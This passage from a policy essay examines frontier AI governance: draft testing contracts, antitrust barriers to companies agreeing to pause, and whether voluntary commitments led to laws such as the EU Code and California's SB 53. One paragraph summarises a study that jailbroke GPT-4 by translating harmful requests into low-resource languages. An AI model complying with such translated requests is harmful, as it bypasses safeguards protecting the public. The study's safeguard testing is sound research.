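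4. **Benefits.** Member states accept the result in place of tests of their own.
5. **Breach.** The company breaks the contract if it releases a model early, refuses access or hides relevant results.
6. **Remedy.** Within three days an emergency arbitrator can order the company to withdraw the model. The company also pays a fixed sum for every day of the breach.
7. **Exit.** Either side can leave with twelve months' notice, but any model already in training stays covered.

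The fourth clause addresses Nick Clegg's complaint about having to satisfy every country's testers separately. The sixth clause sets a fixed sum because nobody could calculate the damage done by twenty missing days of testing.

If a competitor then announced a similar model and the company released its own on day ten, the four legal models would treat the release in very different ways.

| Model | Breach | Remedy | Exit |
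|---|---|---|---|
| INTELSAT | The company breaks the operating agreement. Its government's treaty duties are separate. | The other signatories suspend or expel it. Arbitrators settle disputes. | The company's government passes on the notice, then designates another company, signs in its place or leaves too. |
| Seabed mining | The company breaks its contract. Its government breaks the treaty only if its supervision was inadequate. | The body fines the company, or ends the contract after repeated serious violations. A tribunal can review the penalty. | The company can give up the contract, but loses its permission to build covered models. |
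| Influenza vaccines | The company breaks its contract. No government is responsible. | Arbitrators decide. | The company leaves under the contract's terms and loses the benefits. |
| Christchurch Call | The company has broken a public promise but no law. | Governments and campaigners criticise it. | The company can leave at any time. |

The influenza model fits the outline most closely, but the example shows its weakness. If the new AI model is worth more to the company than the daily payment, the company may just pay. An order to withdraw the AI model would be more effective, but a court, probably an American one, would have to enforce it and might hesitate to take a popular product away from millions of people at the request of a foreign body.

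Seabed mining has the strongest remedy because the company needs the contract to operate. For AI, states would first have to prohibit anyone from building covered models without such a contract, and the company's signature would then hardly be voluntary. Jurisdictional certification would reach a similar result through national licences, with no contract between the company and the international body. A sensible intermediate step would be for the home government to also sign a contract of the influenza type, promising not to block the testers' access and to enforce the arbitrator's orders in its own courts. This would close the gap that the Anglo-Iranian judgment exposed, because the government itself would have made a promise.

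### Agreements among companies alone

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of leading AI companies discussed limits they might agree on among themselves. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

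OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, and a better model has a lower score. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter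 than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

A common measure would at least address the complaint that every company writes its own thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called Pachocki's perplexity measure a good candidate, and quoted a commentator from METR who doubted that it was quite right for setting the pace but thought it much better than computing power. But the measure describes a model after its main training run, so it misses what reasoning models gain from later training. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a model far more capable than its perplexity suggests.

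Filling the gaps in OpenAI's proposal would create a legal problem. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a joint promise to hold back new models looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. Safety may not be a defence, either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and defended the ban by arguing that such bidding led to dangerous work.

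Felstead distinguishes several ways to arrange a pause. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but a company that stops alone mostly just lets others get ahead. A formal pact carries the greatest legal risk. Between these options, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal pact, but if one company's failed test also stops its competitors, the contracts together still restrict output. The terms that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

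The outline contract above would avoid most of this risk, because a failed test delays only the model that failed. For the same reason, it gives a company no assurance that its competitors will hold back. If the company insisted on being bound only while its main competitors had signed the same terms, the contract would become more like a pact.

### The September lawsuit and the exemption debate

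Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, making subscriptions worth less. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the public replies from the other companies' leaders as the acceptance. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It cites no leaked emails or secret meetings. The plaintiffs want an injunction and three times their losses.

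Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety discussions. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, a colleague confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Nor do they object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). Their case has an obvious weakness, since several executives can publicly support the same idea without agreeing to do anything. But even a weak case is expensive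 to defend against, and this one gives company lawyers, including OpenAI's, a reason to advise against replying to the next such essay.

Few people outside the AI companies want to give them an antitrust exemption. The companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad one, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), critics of corporate power, similarly called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

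Antitrust specialists were less worried. Most respondents to a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would be useful. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thought companies already had more room to coordinate than the debate suggested (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). This seems right for sharing test methods or accident reports, but it is much less clear for the limits on capability that Amodei and Altman were proposing.

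### What a government's participation would cure

A company's protection from an antitrust claim depends on whether a government requires the conduct or has legal power to authorise it. The government's presence at the talks, or its signature on a voluntary accord, would do little to protect the company. The plaintiffs in California point out that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency compelled the companies to act.

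Official guidance would help somewhat more. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promise to weigh the benefits of genuine safety research instead of condemning it automatically. A company can also ask the department whether it would challenge a particular plan. But a favourable answer does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It gives companies a legal defence when they follow a voluntary agreement that federal officials have approved and supervise. The government used the Act this way in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It would have to find a threat to national defence before doing the same for AI.

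A legal duty would be the most complete solution to the antitrust problem. Felstead argues that if a statute required developers to stop at a given threshold, the problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. A treaty could have the same effect once the United States had put it into American law. But each country has its own competition law, so companies that were safe in an American court might still face action by the European Commission. Similarly, a request from the British or Korean government would not protect companies in a California court.

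Congress could still enforce poor limits by statute, since the companies that chose them might have picked ones that suited themselves. An American law also would not stop a developer in China, which is why Amodei's third step depends on governments.

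## Whether voluntary agreements lead to law or take its place

A statute would make a limit on AI development enforceable and would mostly remove the antitrust risk of agreeing to one, so it matters whether voluntary agreements make a statute more likely. Supporters of company commitments tend to call them a first step, as Bengio and Hendrycks did after the Seoul summit. Critics such as Yew and Judge think companies offer them to prevent legislation.

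### What each view predicts

If the supporters are right, legislatures should write the promises into law within a few years and apply them to companies that never signed an agreement. Governments that hosted the agreements should be among the first to legislate. Companies that have accepted a duty voluntarily should also resist less when a legislature makes it compulsory.

If the critics are right, officials will cite voluntary agreements as a reason not to legislate, and one agreement will follow another with no bill in between. Companies will also offer their signatures as a way to satisfy proposed laws, and the agreements may shift towards subjects on which nobody was planning to legislate.

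The same voluntary agreement can supply wording for a law in one country and an excuse for delaying one in another, so both sets of predictions can come true. A statute that resembles an earlier promise may not have resulted from it, because the legislature may already have been working on the statute when the promise was made.

### The executive order of 2023

In July 2023, the fact sheet reproduced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* called the first American commitments "a critical step" and said that the administration would develop an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation.

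President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government how they protected the model's weights and what red-teaming had found. Companies had promised three months earlier to protect weights and red-team their models, and now they had to report on both. When Apple joined the commitments in July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) said that the order had "built on the voluntary commitments".

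The legislation never came, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. AGORA now lists the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* as defunct. Events had followed the supporters' prediction for just under fifteen months. The order was easy to undo because a president can cancel an executive order in a day, while repealing a statute takes a vote in Congress. The companies' promises outlasted the order, but they were meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues, so their status after January 2025 was unclear.

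### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice turns promises much like those companies made at Seoul into a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. But the companies' promises cannot explain why the Act exists, because work on it began first. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament voted to add rules for the models behind systems like ChatGPT in June 2023, a month before the White House commitments. EU governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day Britain and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments.

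Voluntary agreements could still affect what the law means in practice. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models take up only a few lines. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice supplies the detail, and the Act required the officials organising it to take account of international approaches. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code.

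The Commission published a first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. It included eight of the Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. More than a dozen smaller firms also signed. xAI accepted the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. None of the Chinese companies that had accepted the Seoul commitments was on the list.

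The Act still binds Meta, even though it refused to sign the Code. A company that stays out of the Code has to show by other means that it is meeting the Act's requirements, and can expect more questions from the Commission. These requirements began to apply on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the requirements in August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaches of the Act, but the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

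So Meta gave up a convenient way of proving compliance, while companies lost nothing by ignoring the Seoul commitments. This difference may explain why Mistral signed the Code after failing to publish the framework it had promised at Seoul. Under the Code, a company whose model poses systemic risk must write a framework and show it unredacted to the Commission's AI Office. The public may see only a summary, so outsiders could know less about a company that follows the Code than about one that kept its Seoul commitments.

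### California's SB 53

California provides better evidence for the first-step view, because legislators there used an existing voluntary practice to justify a law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. In SB 53's findings, the legislature wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, so reporting had to become mandatory.

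The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models used internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

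In paragraph II of the Seoul text, companies promised to set thresholds. Both the Code and SB 53 have a counterpart to these thresholds, and METR quotes the relevant clauses in its review of safety frameworks.

| | Seoul, paragraph II | EU Code, Measure 4.1 | SB 53, section 22757.12(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company does | Sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated | Defines measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached | Publishes, and complies with, a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk |
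| Who chooses the threshold | The company, with outside input "as appropriate" | The company, but the AI Office can examine its choice | The company |
| If the company does nothing | Its reputation may suffer | The Commission can enforce the AI Act | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |

The laws let companies choose their own thresholds, but under SB 53, a company that publishes a threshold and then ignores it has broken the law. Requiring thresholds at all is also an advance, since METR found that three of the twelve published frameworks, those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, had no capability thresholds.

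But requiring a company to follow its own framework gives it a reason to write a vague one. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Seoul text likewise allows approaches to evolve, but without a deadline for disclosing changes. The SB 53 rule would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, and SB 53 never requires a company to halt. The Code comes closer to paragraph IV of the Seoul text, because its signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable.

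The companies' conduct in California fits both views. Anthropic's chief executive had warned against overly prescriptive legislation in the debate over SB 1047, but the company endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 proposing that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. This gives critics a clear example of a company offering a voluntary agreement in place of a legal duty. Legislators adopted only a narrow version of the idea, under which the state may accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents.

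Plaintiffs are already citing California's SB 53 in court. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The plaintiffs use the law to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that its AI acted autonomously. But the law may not last. The White House (2026) proposed a national policy framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Congress had not enacted it by July, but the proposal shows that a voluntary practice can become state law while federal officials try to undo it.

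### The Hiroshima code and the OECD's company reports

The G7's code of conduct falls between the Seoul commitments and these laws, because governments wrote it but companies can choose whether to follow it. The governments published it on 30 October 2023, at the end of talks that Japan had begun in Hiroshima. It sets out eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as testing models before release and reporting publicly on their limits.

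In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting system in which companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. Thirteen companies pledged to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese firms such as Fujitsu and NTT. Meta and xAI were not among them. The OECD published the first reports that April. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, notes the overlap with the companies that signed at Seoul and regards the OECD as a reliable place to turn high politics into practices that states can then put into national regulation.

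Unlike the Seoul commitments, the system has an institution that collects the documents and a common set of questions, so a reader can compare what two companies wrote on the same point. But it has no check on whether the answers are true, and a company can decline to report, or describe a weak practice in confident language, without penalty. A legislature could fairly easily make the questionnaire compulsory and punish false answers, and SB 53 already forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Japan, which led the process, has not done this, and the AI law it passed in May 2025 contains no penalties for companies.

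### Britain and South Korea after their summits

The two governments that announced the Seoul commitments took opposite courses at home. Britain has passed no law on frontier models. A week before the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July. By December 2026 it had introduced no such bill. eWeek reported in July 2026 that the government was weighing a legal requirement for testing before release, and a parliamentary committee called for a bill that September. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Andy Burnham, now prime minister, indicated that international principles should come first.

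Critics would expect this outcome, but it is harder to show that voluntary agreements caused it. They probably made delay easier to defend. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI now give the AI Security Institute their main models before release, so a minister can say that the most important part of a bill is happening anyway. But in 2025 the government also refused to sign the Paris statement and replaced "safety" with "security" in the institute's name, and Rachovitsa explains this change in policy as Britain aligning itself with the new American administration. A government with that aim might well have avoided regulating American companies even if they had promised nothing.

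South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers of models above a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, which is close to the first outcome in the Seoul text. The maximum fine is small, at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing any. Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for several years, so the summit may have affected the law's timing more than its substance.

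Only one of the two governments legislated, which suggests that domestic politics does more than the agreement to determine whether a law follows. Legislators in Seoul, like those in Brussels, already had a bill.

### The New Delhi commitments

At New Delhi in February 2026, companies made commitments on usage data and language testing. The data would help governments study AI's effects on jobs and skills, and the tests would also cover cultural settings that developers have neglected. Neither commitment provides for a halt or mentions weapons or loss of control.

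Language testing has some bearing on severe risk. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, in which GPT-4 had little training. By trying several of these languages for each request, they got the model to cooperate with 79 percent of the requests, compared with under 1 percent in English. A company that tested its safeguards in many languages could find and fix this weakness. But the New Delhi commitment concerns how well models work for people who speak those languages, and a company could fulfil it by measuring the quality of translations or medical advice, without testing its safeguards.

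The new subjects were reasonable ones for India to choose. Most countries have no frontier AI developer, and many governments have more immediate reasons to care whether a model works well for their citizens than whether a Californian company has set the right threshold for biological risk. The open letter to Sunak had criticised the Bletchley Park summit for neglecting such concerns. But by the fourth summit, companies could make new commitments without saying anything further about the risks that had first led governments to name those companies. India's government had concluded in November 2025 that it did not need a separate AI law for now, so it was not preparing to write the new commitments into law.

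### The White House accord of September 2026

The United States is the only government that is party to the accord of 29 September 2026, and all six companies that signed it (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) have their headquarters there. The accord is formally titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is just the president's preferred name for AI.

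Mascellino describes four layers in the accord. First, each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. The outside auditor is the most significant addition, since the Seoul text let a company decide how far to involve outsiders, if at all, and SB 53 does not require an audit. But the four layers include no thresholds and no promise to stop if the controls fail.

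At first the accord had no timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported the dates that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on in early December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee by then. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan's description of them as voluntary is more accurate.

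*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg conceived the accord and circulated the draft. The idea came out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped to gather support, and two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials had also worked on the text. Unlike at Seoul, there is direct evidence that an executive of a regulated company drafted the rules, and that he did so after discussing them with the politician who has most control over which bills the House considers. Even so, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch at which the others agreed to the accord.

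Under the accord's own wording, it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law eventually, as quoted in the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw in it a balance between regulation and the freedom that innovation needs. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but listed questions it left open. This support differs from Zuckerberg's, because someone who values the accord as self-regulation may not want a law to follow.

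Critics doubted that self-regulation would be enough. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, questioned trusting it so much after the year's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit if the government required accreditation, but the question is a good one because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that is too strict.

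So far, the politics around the accord have gone as the critics predicted. Trump called the accord "morally binding", praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and said that models were too complex for outsiders to get into easily. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress cannot agree on. Johnson told reporters that technological change had made the House's earlier legislative proposals obsolete. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps, or had promised them before.

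This could change quickly, because Democrats will lead the Congress that convenes in January 2027, and LaCasse reports that people in the industry have begun making proposals. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has asked Congress to legislate immediately and include a standalone AI regulator. If the auditors are at work by then, the new Congress could make an existing practice compulsory, as California did. It would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

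### The Dumfries House Principles

No state is a party to the most recent agreement. In September 2026 King Charles invited leaders of the AI industry to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then ran confidential talks that produced ten principles, which it published on 4 December. The King's involvement did not make the principles a commitment by the United Kingdom.

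According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the principles call for sharing AI's benefits fairly and for humans to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions. They also call for developers to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design", a phrase LaCasse quotes. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system".

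It is not certain that anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, following the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation says only that people from these companies, Amazon and others contributed to the principles. The difference matters if a company later acts against one of the principles, because a contributor has promised less than a signatory.

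George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, welcomed the principles and said that safety should set "the pace of progress". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that people must keep control of AI. The foundation's announcement quotes no critics. Its most useful reservation came from John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, who supports the principles. He said that engineers would have to put them into practice by making clear who was accountable at each stage of a system's life and by being able to intervene when things went wrong. LaCasse noted that it was unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

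The principles are only a small step towards law. A legislature could copy the Seoul thresholds or the accord's audits into a bill, but it would have to devise nearly all the rules needed to enforce a duty to be prudent. The principles are not much of an obstacle to law either, because they disclaim any regulatory purpose and so give governments little excuse for not regulating.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

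Four days before the Dumfries House announcement, Burnham proposed a more ambitious agreement. Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and India. Burnham wants to use it to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

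Burnham has presented the compact as an agreement among nations, and as of early December 2026 no plan for companies to sign it is publicly known. Business groups normally send recommendations to G20 leaders through a forum called the B20, so companies would at least have an advisory role. Two of the compact's four subjects, disclosure and independent checks, would require companies to do more than advise.

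The G20 cannot make law, and its leaders' declarations do not bind their governments. If the compact is such a declaration, each member would have to decide whether to require disclosure and checks by statute or ask its companies for them. Britain would face that choice first, and without a domestic bill it would again rely on what companies agree to do.
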